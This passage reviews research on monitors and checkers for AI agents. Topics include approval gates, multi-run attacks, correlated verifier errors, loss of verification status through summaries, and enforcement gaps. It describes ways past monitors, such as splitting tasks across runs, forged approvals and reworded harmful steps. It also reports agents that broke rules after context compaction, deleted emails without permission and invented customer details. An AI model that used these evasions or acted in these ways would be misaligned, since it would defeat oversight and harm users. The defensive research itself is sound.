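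Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate faults. Ten had no human approval step, but that figure isn't an estimate of how common the problem is. It comes from a simpler check for whether an approval step exists anywhere in the workflow. A workflow with approval on the wrong branch would pass that check but fail the path search.

In one framework, the tool recognises a human step by looking for "human" in its name, so it misses an approval step called "manager_review" and would probably count a text-editing step called "humanize" as an approval. The result also stops being reliable if the agents change the graph while running. The graph shows the order of steps but not whether the framework actually holds a payment while a person decides, and the frameworks Khan tested fell short on this.

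Agentproof takes the developer's rules as given, while *Tether* (2026) describes a way to test them. A language model tries to prove that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, can break a stated safety requirement, and the proof-checking language Lean verifies the proof. If the requirement does not hold, the model looks for a sequence that breaks it. Neither method can supply a missing requirement.

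### Approval that is both present and recent

An approval can be genuine but out of date. Ferrando built a monitor for an agent that responds to computer failures. Before the agent can make a risky repair, the monitor requires two things:

(approval completed within the last 6 steps) AND (backup completed within the last 3 steps)

The monitor holds the repair request, reviews the recorded events, and then releases or rejects the request. Approval must come from a separate, trusted event, not from a model's statement that someone approved the repair. After a rejection, the agent can get a new approval and try again.

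The monitor measures an approval's age in recorded steps, so its decision can depend on which events it receives. Suppose the agent gets approval, takes eight other recorded steps and then requests the repair. The approval is nine steps old, and the monitor rejects the request. If a developer had filtered out four routine diagnostic steps to save computing time, the approval would seem five steps old and the monitor would accept the request. Measuring the approval's age in clock time would avoid this problem.

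The monitor also needs information about what each approval covers. In one test, Ferrando removed the labels linking approvals to incidents, and the monitor accepted an approval for incident A as permission to send a report about incident B. With the labels, it blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. When it received the reporting requests but no approval events, it also blocked the two safe reports. These tests were small and scripted, so they show how the failures arise but not how often.

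Ferrando also proves the general result behind them, that no monitor can answer correctly for both of two histories that look identical to it but require different answers.

### When one run is not enough

Checking every action in a run misses violations that appear only across several runs. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work unattended through a long series of runs, with a checker that keeps no memory between runs. An attacker can spread a forbidden task over several runs so that each part looks harmless. If everything the checker receives is equally likely under attack and in normal use, the checker must raise the alarm equally often in both cases. A checker that catches 90% of such attacks would also raise false alarms on 90% of the matching harmless series. A more capable model can't change this, but extra evidence can, such as a permanent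 record of all the runs.

Small risks also accumulate over repeated runs. If each run has a 5% chance of a successful attack and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in 14 runs is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. Wu and colleagues found that, with an ordinary checker, attacks succeeded in 2.9% of five-run series, 6.2% of ten-run series and 6.2% of twenty-run series. Independent runs with the same risk would have produced a figure of about 11% for twenty runs, so the formula overstated the risk for the longest series.

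Wu and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage if every irreversible action must pass one gate that keeps count:

expected number of unauthorised actions ≤ *B* + *m* − 1 + *m*/δ

Here *B* is the number of suspicious actions that the system tolerates before it halts, and *m* is the maximum number of irreversible actions in one run. The symbol δ is the lowest probability that the checker catches a run containing an unauthorised action that the fixed rules accepted. With *B* = 3, *m* = 2 and δ = 0.5, the limit is 8, whether the agent works for ten runs or ten thousand. That limit would be too high for a company that cannot accept even one bad transfer. The value of δ must also hold for every possible attack, which is hard to show by testing.

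Some rules concern the reasons for a decision, and checking them can require comparing runs. Suppose an agent may delay a payment because of a faulty invoice but not because of the supplier's nationality. A single delayed payment doesn't show which reason the agent acted on, so an auditor would have to run the same case again with only the nationality changed. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves that, for rules of this kind, a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violations. Any single run is consistent with the rule, so any alarm about it would be false.

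### Checking an answer several times

The coverage theorem assumes that the checker never makes a mistake. A system can compensate for a fallible checker by asking several times. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) calls its version of this repeated checking with regeneration. One model writes an answer and *n* checkers vote on it. If fewer than *k* approve, the system discards the answer and the model writes a new one. This works for a payment request that the system is still holding, but not for a payment it has already made.

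Let *b* be the share of answers that are bad. Suppose each checker approves a bad answer with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that a bad answer passes is the chance of at least *k* approvals:

P_bad = Σ (from *i* = *k* to *n*) C(*n*, *i*) × *q*^*i* × (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *i*)

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* checkers out of *n*. P_good is the same formula with the approval rate for good answers. The failure rate is the share of accepted answers that are bad:

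failure rate = *b* × P_bad / (*b* × P_bad + (1 − *b*) × P_good)

If one check costs *r* times as much as writing one answer, the average cost of an accepted answer is (1 + *n* × *r*) divided by the same denominator, because it includes the cost of rejected attempts.

The failure rate can fall exponentially as compute increases. Suppose the answer that checkers approve most often is safe, and the developer sets the required share of approvals just below that answer's approval rate. As the number of checkers grows, the share of approvals for any answer gets close to its true rate. The most-approved answer therefore passes almost every time, while the chance that any other answer passes shrinks exponentially. Compute grows only in proportion to the number of checkers.

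If the answer that checkers are most likely to approve is unsafe, more checking makes things worse by increasing its advantage over safe answers. Suppose each checker approves a persuasive but unsafe answer 95% of the time and the best safe answer 90% of the time. If 20 checkers must all approve, the unsafe answer passes 36% of the time and the safe one 12%. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully rule out an unsafe favourite when the number of possible answers is enormous.

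The method was tested on two prompts, with six checkers and 1,000 accepted answers for each prompt. In the first, a user pressed GPT-4o-mini to accept a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. The failure rate fell from 62% to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. In the second, an attacker tried to get a password out of a customer service bot, and the failure rate fell from 22% to 3.2%. The 22% comes from an earlier sample of 50 answers. The counts in the main test imply a starting rate of about 15% (168 unsafe answers out of 1,137).

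### Whether the errors are independent

The password test also shows how far off the simple formula can be. Watts and Sokol write that an answer needed four approvals out of six, but their predictions match the formula for three. The formula predicts that 8% of unsafe answers would pass if three approvals were needed, and about 1% if four were. In the test, 32 of the 168 unsafe answers passed, or 19%.

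The formula fails because it uses the same approval rate for every bad answer. Some bad answers fool most checkers and others fool almost none, and the convincing ones get through. Watts and Sokol's second estimate uses a separate approval rate for each sampled answer. In the password task, cutting the failure rate to a tenth adds about 3.5 times the cost of an unchecked answer under the simple formula, and 13.4 times under the second estimate.

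Even that may be too optimistic for very low failure rates. Watts and Sokol project that one failure in a trillion is achievable at 160 times the basic cost, but they base this on 50 sampled answers. If one answer in 1,000 were unsafe and fooled every checker, the sample would probably not include any such answer. These answers alone would keep the failure rate at about one in 1,000 or higher, however many checkers voted.

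Writing a new answer may not help if the checker misjudges every answer to the same prompt. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports that one verifier's errors on a group of answers to the same prompt tended to occur together. This could mean that the verifier repeats its mistakes or that some prompts are harder than others. In either case, a failure rate measured on one prompt may not hold for another.

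Using different models as checkers is an obvious remedy, but it helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

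9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would give only as much information as about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%.

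People often disagree on these items, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. The exact correlation may not hold for unsafe actions, although auditors from different model families can share blind spots there too. If it did hold, two payments checkers that each miss 10% of unsafe transfers would both miss 4.5% of them, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

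## Experiments on what information reaches the checker

Two checkers with fully independent judgement may still approve the same unsafe transfer if both read the same misleading note. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) defines the general problem, in which a weakly supported claim passes through a boundary, such as a tool call, and then appears strongly supported even though no evidence was added. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu measured how one form of this, "verification-status laundering", changes checkers' decisions. In this form, a handoff passes on the claim that someone authorised an action but omits the fact that nobody verified it.

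### One action with four different notes

Hu wrote 40 risky actions and 16 safe ones. Each risky action, such as approving a $9,800 invoice with no matching purchase order, would be fine with verified authorisation. Without it, a checker should refuse or ask a person. The safe actions are routine, such as restarting a test server that is returning errors.

Eleven models served as monitors. Each monitor judged every action with four different notes:

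1. No claim: the note contains only the request.
2. Claim marked unverified: "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized".
3. Mark lost: "this action is authorized".
4. Claim marked verified: "VERIFIED: this action is authorized".

The main measure is the status-loss effect:

Δ_status = p_lost − p_unverified

*p* is the approval rate for the risky actions with the given note. For the nine open models, Hu calculated this rate from the probability that the model would answer APPROVE, so a rate of 5% is an average probability, not the share of actions approved. For the two models available only through an online service, Hu sampled five answers per action. The table shows results for six of the eleven monitors.

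| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Mark lost | Marked verified | Δ_status (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% | 88.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% | 92.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% | 0.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

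The first four monitors approved far more of the risky actions when the mark was removed. They also treated unverified claims almost the same as verified ones.

A monitor can be unsafe even if marking claims as unverified has little effect on it. Mistral-7B approved everything with or without the mark, so its detection *d* was zero on these actions. Qwen2.5-3B approved only 4% of the risky actions when the note made no claim, but 99% when the note contained a claim marked as unverified. The claim seems to have outweighed the mark. More faithful handoffs would not help either monitor.

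The Qwen2.5-14B monitor approved 75% of the risky actions when there was no claim and 9% when the claim was marked "UNVERIFIED", so it apparently treated the word as a warning about the whole request, not just the claim. If a handoff dropped both the claim and the mark, the monitor would still approve most of the risky actions.

The note without the mark also leaves out who made the claim, so Hu tested other wordings. When the claim was labelled only "requester-reported", Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the risky actions, compared with 16% for "UNVERIFIED" in the same test. Naming the source was therefore much less effective than saying that nobody had checked the claim. An explicit warning reduced approval to 0% for all three monitors in this test.

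### How ordinary handoffs lose the mark

Hu measured how often ordinary handoffs lose the mark by having five small models summarise notes that contained a marked claim. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, labelled 60 of the summaries without knowing which model had written each one. Between 10 and 13% of the summaries lost the meaning of the mark and presented the authorisation as a fact. Almost all of these came from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lost the mark in 5 to 7 of its 12 summaries, while three of the other four models never lost it.

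Memory notes lost the meaning of the marks much more often. Five models each compressed 50 marked claims into short notes. Mistral-7B lost the mark's meaning in 36% of its notes and Llama-3.1-8B in 90%, with the other three models in between. Llama hadn't lost the mark in any of its 12 summaries, so the loss probably depends on both the model and the instructions it gets for shortening the text.

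Hu then ran the steps in sequence. Qwen2.5-1.5B summarised each marked claim, Qwen2.5-7B compressed the summary into a memory note, and a monitor based its decision on that note.

| Monitor | Risky actions approved, mark kept | Risky actions approved, after the chain | Safe requests refused, mark kept | Safe requests refused, after the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
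| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

With the mark in place, Qwen2.5-14B stopped every risky action but also refused every safe request. The safe requests carried the same unverified claim as the risky ones, and the monitor apparently reacted to the mark regardless of the action.

The chain made all three monitors more permissive, but Qwen2.5-14B became better at telling risky actions from safe ones. After the chain, it approved all the safe requests and still refused 43% of the risky actions. The other two monitors became worse at distinguishing them. The gap between the refusal rates for risky and safe actions shrank from 38 points to 19 for Llama and from 49 to 33 for Qwen2.5-7B.

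### Repairs that stay in the text

Putting the missing mark back only partly reduced approval of risky actions. For 15 risky actions whose status the chain had removed, Hu added "UNVERIFIED, requester-reported" to the end of each note. Approval fell by 15 to 27 percentage points, but the monitors still approved 41% to 69% of these actions, compared with at most 8% when they saw the original marked notes.

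In 11 of the 15 notes, the chain had dropped both the claim of authorisation and its status, so the new tag had nothing to refer to and the monitors had been approving a bare request. This is still a harmful loss of information, but it doesn't fit Hu's definition of laundering, which requires the claim to survive. Some of the rise in approvals after the full chain may therefore have a cause other than laundering.

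A better summariser didn't solve the problem either. When Hu replaced Qwen2.5-1.5B with Llama-3.1-8B, the share of notes that kept some wording about verification rose from 59% to 98%. But two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions, down from 53% and 58%. The test was small enough that this ten-point drop could be chance. Both rates were still far above the 0 to 4% that the monitors approved with the original mark.

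Hu thinks this happened because the better summaries often separated the warning from the claim. One ended "... is authorized and within policy. Verification not available", so the monitor read a confident statement first and a vague remark after it. In a further test, placing the tag right next to the claim reduced approval more than placing it at the end, but with only four notes per monitor, this is weak evidence for the explanation.

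Hu also instructed six monitors to count authorisation only if someone had verified it, and otherwise to refuse or escalate. The status-loss effect disappeared for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B but grew for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B began refusing many safe requests even when the note contained the word "VERIFIED". A developer could reasonably use such an instruction after testing it on a particular monitor, but would have to retest it after changing the model.

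### How far these results carry over

Hu's comparison of the four notes is good evidence of cause and effect in these monitors, because the action and the claim stayed the same. It doesn't show how often the mistake would happen in a real company, because Hu chose borderline actions for which authorisation should decide the matter and left out those a capable monitor would always refuse.

Some of the labels are also debatable. Moving an optional talk to next week at the organiser's request is labelled safe, but cancelling an optional design-review meeting is labelled risky, even though approving the cancellation would hardly be a serious failure.

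The effect was smaller on requests that other researchers had written. Across nine open models, losing the mark raised average approval by 7 points on 754 harmful prompts and by 11 points on 250 unsafe tool requests. The notes in these tests still recorded that a supervisor had reported the authorisation, so they were also changed less than in the main experiment.

The open monitors in the main experiment date from 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A company choosing a checker today could use a much stronger model. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed the largest effect, so newer models are not necessarily immune. But Hu didn't test any frontier model as a monitor.

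Two other experiments included newer models, but they tested whether worker agents keep following rules, not whether checkers get the right evidence. Both studied compaction, in which software replaces a long conversation with a summary to free up space. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100, and later asked for something that would break it. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, never broke a rule while they had the full conversation, but they broke the rules in 30% of runs after compaction.

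Violation rates differed widely between models, from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. But much of this difference came from the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke company-specific rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. In a wider set of runs, some with an attacker, agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but they broke 38% of the rules it had not kept.

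In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before its context was compacted into a summary, but it did afterwards in 30 of them. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (37%).

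A checker that receives its policy or evidence through such summaries would probably suffer similar losses. Better judgement would help only if the checker noticed that something was missing and asked for it.

### A permission for one task

A payment tool could also check for permission itself, without relying on the checker's reading of a summary. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested a system of this kind with four roles. A fixed program called the supervisor passes a task to a researcher agent, which gathers information and writes a summary. A validator agent approves or rejects the task from the summary, without knowing where the information came from. An executor then carries out approved tasks, but only if two further checks succeed:

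- The approval must come with a signed token for this particular task and the resources it needs. The executor accepts each token only once.
- A separate policy must allow the action.

The signature is a code that software computes from the token's contents and a secret key, so any change to the contents makes the signature invalid. In the payments pipeline, a token might name invoice 12, the supplier's account and 14,000 dollars. A worker could not use it to pay a different account or pay the same invoice twice.

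*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the Agent Payments Protocol, describes a similar arrangement for purchases by AI agents. The signed permission to pay contains a digital fingerprint of the merchant-signed checkout, so verification fails if someone tries to use the permission for another checkout.

Safin and colleagues ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times under two attacks. In one attack, they replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals and held the secret key, so it could also produce valid tokens. Every unsafe action went ahead without the executor's checks, and none did with them.

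That 0% shows only that the executor enforced the policy it had received, which contained the same safe and unsafe labels that the researchers used to score the test. In the product *c* × *d* × *e*, the design set this final check's coverage and detection to 1, so the experiment tested only its enforcement. Safin and colleagues acknowledge this and repeated the test with a policy written without the labels, and the unsafe rate was again 0%. But the same team wrote the tasks and both policies, and the new policy happened to agree with all 60 labels, whereas a real company's policy could easily omit something.

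The signature did not help against this attacker. In a smaller test, the token check alone stopped no unsafe actions, while the policy check alone stopped all of them. A valid signature shows that the key holder issued the permission, but not that the action is allowed. Signed tokens should still stop an attacker who doesn't have the key, but the study did not test this.

In the other attack, the researcher agent retrieved a document containing a forged approval. The validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, although Hu's results might suggest that it would approve more of them. It became more cautious and also blocked 49% of the safe tasks. The forgery was rather obvious because it included a confidence score and a statement of its origin. A more ordinary-looking email might have worked better. Because the validator refused every unsafe task, this attack didn't test the executor's checks.

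Safin and colleagues then added a filter that removed claims of prior approval from the summary before the validator read it. False blocking fell from 49% to 7%. The validator also approved three of the 72 unsafe attempts, and the executor stopped all three. These are the only cases in the study where the final check caught a mistake that the validator made by itself.

This filter removes text from what the checker sees, as Anthropic does when it removes the agent's own explanations. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports that adding information about an action's observed effects reduces both harm and false blocking.

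### Verification status as structured data

Hu concludes that systems should store verification status as structured data attached to the claim, and that the monitor should read it directly before approving an action. For the 14,000-dollar transfer, the data might look like this:

```
claim:      finance approved this transfer
applies to: invoice 12, 14,000 dollars
source:     email, sender not confirmed
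status:     unverified
```

Ordinary software would carry this record along unchanged, and each handoff would include a reference to it. A worker could still write "supplier payment, approved by finance" in its summary, but the checker would look up the record and find that nobody had confirmed the approval. Only a confirmation through finance's own system could change the approval's status.

The record has to stay outside the text that models rewrite. Hu put the status inside the note as a field in JSON, a common data format. Qwen2.5-7B kept the status in at least 85% of its summaries, but Llama-3.1-8B kept it in only 10%, even though Llama had always kept the same information when it was written in ordinary prose.

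Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, gives a more general reason not to rely on the text. If an agent reads a hostile web page and saves a paraphrase, the saved note may look just like one based on trusted information. Ferrando's result on identical-looking histories then implies that no gate that reads only the text can judge both notes correctly.

Louck's system therefore labels each piece of information by the channel through which it arrived, such as a user's message or an outside web page. A summary inherits the label of its least trusted source. If untrusted information determines a payment's recipient, the system allows the payment only if two independent trusted sources confirm the recipient or the user gives a single-use permission for that exact action and amount. In tests with eight models, no attack on this system succeeded, while attacks on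 earlier defences succeeded up to 68% of the time. A computer check of a small mathematical model supports the design, but the guarantee depends on the labels being correct. If an attacker took over a trusted channel, false information would arrive with a trusted label.

Two studies also provide direct evidence that keeping important information separate from summaries helps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model copy users' instructions into a list, which the software added back after compaction. The list preserved over 90% of the instructions, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary compaction. Chen's software reinserted the original rule after every compaction, and violations returned to 0%. Both methods preserved instructions for workers, so it would still be useful to test whether they can preserve verification status for a checker.

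Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a structured field for factual claims in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. Six agents shared a memory, and a gate admitted new claims only if their source had the type "authoritative" and nothing contradicted them. An agent that later answered questions from the memory repeated false claims 6 to 9% of the time, compared with 22 to 47% under other policies that still let it answer. However, the gate admitted only 13 to 48% of the true claims. It also relied on the declared type, so it could admit a false paraphrase labelled authoritative.

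A single label such as "trusted" can also hide important differences. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a program that keeps separate fields for where a claim came from, what evidence supports it, how long it remains valid and who may receive it. A signed email from finance would show where an approval came from, but the approval could still be mistaken or out of date. In 24 hand-written cases, the program released all five supported statements and none of the 19 unsafe ones. A simpler rule based on source tags released 18 of the 19 unsafe statements. These cases tested the program's rules without a language model, so they don't show whether a model could fill in the fields correctly.

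Other researchers apply the same idea to different parts of the pipeline. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates raw evidence from supported claims in an agent's memory. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares the source of each value in a tool call with what the user authorised. This comparison could flag a bank account number that came from an email when the user had asked the agent to use the company's supplier register.

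Hu did not build or test a complete system of this kind. An AgentSpec rule could read the status field directly, but it would still release the 14,000 dollars if an agent had marked the email as verified because the sender's name looked familiar.

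## Experiments on whether a checker's warning stops the action

Wang uses the term "enforcement gap" for cases where a checker raises a correct warning but the software carries on anyway. To measure this gap, Wang kept the checker the same and changed only what happened after it raised a warning.

### Connecting the flag to a halt

In Wang's tests, a model plans a task, audits its own plan for safety and then revises it. An attacker adds a harmful step to the plan and puts it back after each revision. When the auditor raises a safety flag, the software logs it and continues in one condition, and ends the run in the other. Two models judge from the final plan whether the attacker achieved its goal, and a halted run counts as a failed attack.

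| Test | Attacks that succeed, flag only logged | Attacks that succeed, flag halts the run |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled set, open and closed models | 48.3% | 10.8% |
| Five closed models, 50 tasks | 26.4–58.0% | 0–2.0% |
| Same five models, 200 tasks | 58.0% | 5.3% |
| Grok-4.3 alone, 200 tasks | 62.2% | 31.7% |
| AgentDojo, three models | 56.2% | 15.4% |
| Grok-4 alone, AgentDojo | 76.8% | 47.3% |

Anyone can download the open models' weights but can use the closed models only through their developers' services. The tasks are everyday work such as email, file management and personal finance. Wang took 27 attack goals from AgentDojo, an independent benchmark of attacks on agents.

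The comparison is good evidence that the halt caused the fall, because the auditor and the attacks stayed the same. The absolute rates are less dependable, because when the flag was only logged, attacks on Grok-4 succeeded in 26.4% of runs on the 50-task set but 83.0% on the 200-task set, even though most of the 200 tasks were variants of the 50.

The halt ended only four of 250 runs on harmless tasks (1.6%). In all four, the auditor mistook cautious wording in the plan, such as a step to verify the user's permission, for a safety concern.

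Wang found no setting in AutoGen or LangChain, two toolkits for building agents, that ends a run when a critic raises a safety flag, so developers have to write that code themselves. In Wang's simulations of the two toolkits, adding it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 74% to 24% in one and from 83% to 31% in the other. PolicyGuide's gate has a similar weakness because it is partly advisory.

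### Testing the formula

These results contradict Wang's lower bound on attack success, 1 − *d* × *e*. Wang puts *d* at about 0.71 without explaining where the figure comes from. When the software only logs the flag, *e* is close to 0, so nearly all attacks should succeed. When the flag halts the run, *e* is 1, so at least 29% should succeed. The measured rates in the pooled set were lower in both cases, at 48.3% with logging only and 10.8% with halting. Wang counts the 10.8% as a confirmation because it is below 29%, but 29% is the minimum the bound allows.

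The proof assumes that every attack succeeds unless the software halts it, but many attacks fail anyway. When the flag was only logged, one kind of attack succeeded in 72.4% of runs and another in 4.2%. Wang suggests that agents sometimes stopped by themselves. But they would have had to stop after about 73% of flags to bring attack success down to 48.3%, and that rate doesn't fit an *e* close to 0.

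A simple correction, which Wang doesn't make, is to multiply by *s*, the share of attacks that succeed when nothing blocks them:

attack success ≈ *s* × (1 − *d* × *e*)

With *s* = 0.483, *d* = 0.71 and *e* = 1, this predicts 14%, close to the 10.8% observed. For AgentDojo, it predicts 16%, and Wang measured 15.4%. For the 200 tasks, it predicts 17%, but Wang measured only 5.3%.

This is probably because *d* differs between models. On the 50 tasks, the halt prevented roughly 97% or more of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against each closed model, so those auditors must have flagged far more than 71% of them. The close match in the pooled set may therefore be partly luck.

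### Verdicts that the software cannot read

Connecting the halt helped much less for Grok-4 on AgentDojo and Grok-4.3 on the 200 tasks. Wang attributes this to verdicts the software can't parse. When the auditor hedges or answers in an unexpected format, the software finds no safety flag and the run continues. In the product *c* × *d* × *e*, an objection the software can't read lowers *e*, even when a halt is available.

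Wang's evidence is that no halt occurred in 87% of these runs. But the log would look the same if the auditor had judged the plan safe, so some of these cases may be ordinary detection failures. The text of the verdicts would show which cases these were, but Wang didn't store it for the main experiment.

As a remedy, Wang trained a small model to read the verdicts and decide whether to halt. On ambiguous verdicts, a keyword search let 15.0% of attacks through, an untrained model with suitable instructions let through 2.63%, and the trained model let through 0.71%. But on one type of ambiguous verdict, the trained model also halted every harmless task. The verdicts in these tests were artificial, so real ones may be harder to read.

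A simpler option is to require a fixed format and stop whenever the software can't read the answer, as Nguyen and Tran's fail-closed gate does. Wang's controller instead continues if it doesn't recognise the output. Stopping would be safer, but an auditor that often gives unreadable answers would then block a lot of harmless work.

### Auditors with the same blind spots

Once a flag reliably halts the run, the remaining risk depends mostly on how well the auditor spots harmful steps. Wang tested ten open models, each on harmful steps worded to be hard for it to notice. The share that got past the audit ranged from 16% for Gemma-3-12B to 99% for the much larger R1-Llama-70B, so halting the run on that model's flags would stop almost none of them. The hundredfold range Wang reports compares results from different test conditions. Each model also wrote the harmful steps it audited, so models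 that were better at writing them may have faced a harder test.

Wang compared four defences, all with binding verdicts. The least effective was adding an auditor from another developer, which a company might do to cover one model's blind spots. Attacks succeeded in 10.3% of runs with this defence, compared with 4.5% when each model audited its own plans. Wang attributes this to developers training their models for safety in similar ways, which leaves similar blind spots, but the results for each planner suggest a simpler explanation.

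| Model that wrote the plan | Attacks that succeed, model audits itself | Attacks that succeed, another developer's model audits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.8% | 0.0% |

No attack got past GPT-5.5, whether it audited its own plans or the Claude models' plans. The mixed pairs failed only when a Claude model audited GPT-5.5's plans. GPT-5.5 may simply have been the better auditor in this small test.

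The best defence also checked for differences from a clean plan and halted the run if they were too large. Only 1.1% of attacks succeeded against it. But when Wang let an attacker try eight wordings, 56% to 60% succeeded.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, provide broader evidence on shared errors. They paired 15 open models from five families and had both models in each pair judge the same factual claims. The share of false claims that both accept is:

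both wrong = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Choosing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If two payment checkers each miss 10% of unsafe transfers, lowering the correlation by that amount would reduce the share both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. If each checker instead missed 5% and the correlation stayed at 0.36, both would miss 2.0%.

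The measured benefit of pairing models from different families was also small. Gorbett and colleagues used two methods to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one, both models accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With the other, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixed pairs did slightly worse. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would do better to test a particular pair than to rely on choosing different developers. This fits Kohli's result for judges from different model families.

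Such a test normally requires claims with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues also describe a partial check that works without them. The tester asks both models about a statement and its opposite, such as "this payment is over the limit" and "this payment is within the limit". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. But the check misses a shared error if both accept only the false statement, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones.

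### What agents do after a block

Ending the run stops an attack but also leaves the task unfinished. Many systems instead block a single action and let the agent try something else. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, studied what happens next in simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer. They sorted each run into one of three outcomes:

- Safe success: the final records are correct and the agent broke no safety rule along the way.
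- Unsafe success: the final records are correct, but the agent broke a rule.
- Failure: the final records are wrong.

One experiment compared an agent with no verifier to a system in which a single model planned, acted and verified. After a rejection, the agent could revise its action, but if the verifier rejected three attempts in a row, the software accepted the third anyway. Only 28 runs reached that point, so this rule had little effect on the results. Some coding products instead stop the session after repeated denials.

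With GPT-OSS-20B in retail, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the proposed actions that broke the rules. Yet almost no tasks ended in safe success:

| Model and domain | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier | Unsafe success, no verifier | Unsafe success, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
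| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

All the remaining runs were failures. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) interpret this result as evidence that blocked agents look for other unsafe routes. They summarise it as showing that enforcement reduces safe success, but rate the certainty of the evidence "Very Low", partly because it comes from a single unreplicated study. The table doesn't show a reduction. Safe success was close to zero without the verifier, and slightly higher with the verifier in three of the four rows.

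The verifier's instructions help explain why it caught many violations but had little effect. The most common violation was inventing customer details. In one retail case, a customer hesitated to share personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. The researchers found invented data in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. But they had told the verifier to approve every search for a customer's identity, so it let through the calls that used invented details, and the 94.1% must mostly describe other violations.

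The agents did badly at these tasks even when nothing blocked them, succeeding in only 21.3% of runs with no rejection or tool error. They succeeded in 18.7% of runs with a rejection but no tool error, so the rejections themselves seem to have reduced success only slightly. The clearest drawback was the extra computation, which Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax. The systems with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, although some of this increase came from the separate planning step.

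Blocking actions can increase task success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four fixed rules on a newer version of the airline tasks. Each rule checks a proposed change against the airline's database and, if it blocks the change, gives the agent the reason. With GPT-4o-mini, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

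The rules helped because the airline's booking tool carries out forbidden changes without an error message. If the agent cancels a ticket against policy, the database is wrong and the task fails. A block keeps the database correct and lets the agent refuse the request or find a permitted solution. In the retail version, the tools already reject most forbidden changes, so extra rules added little.

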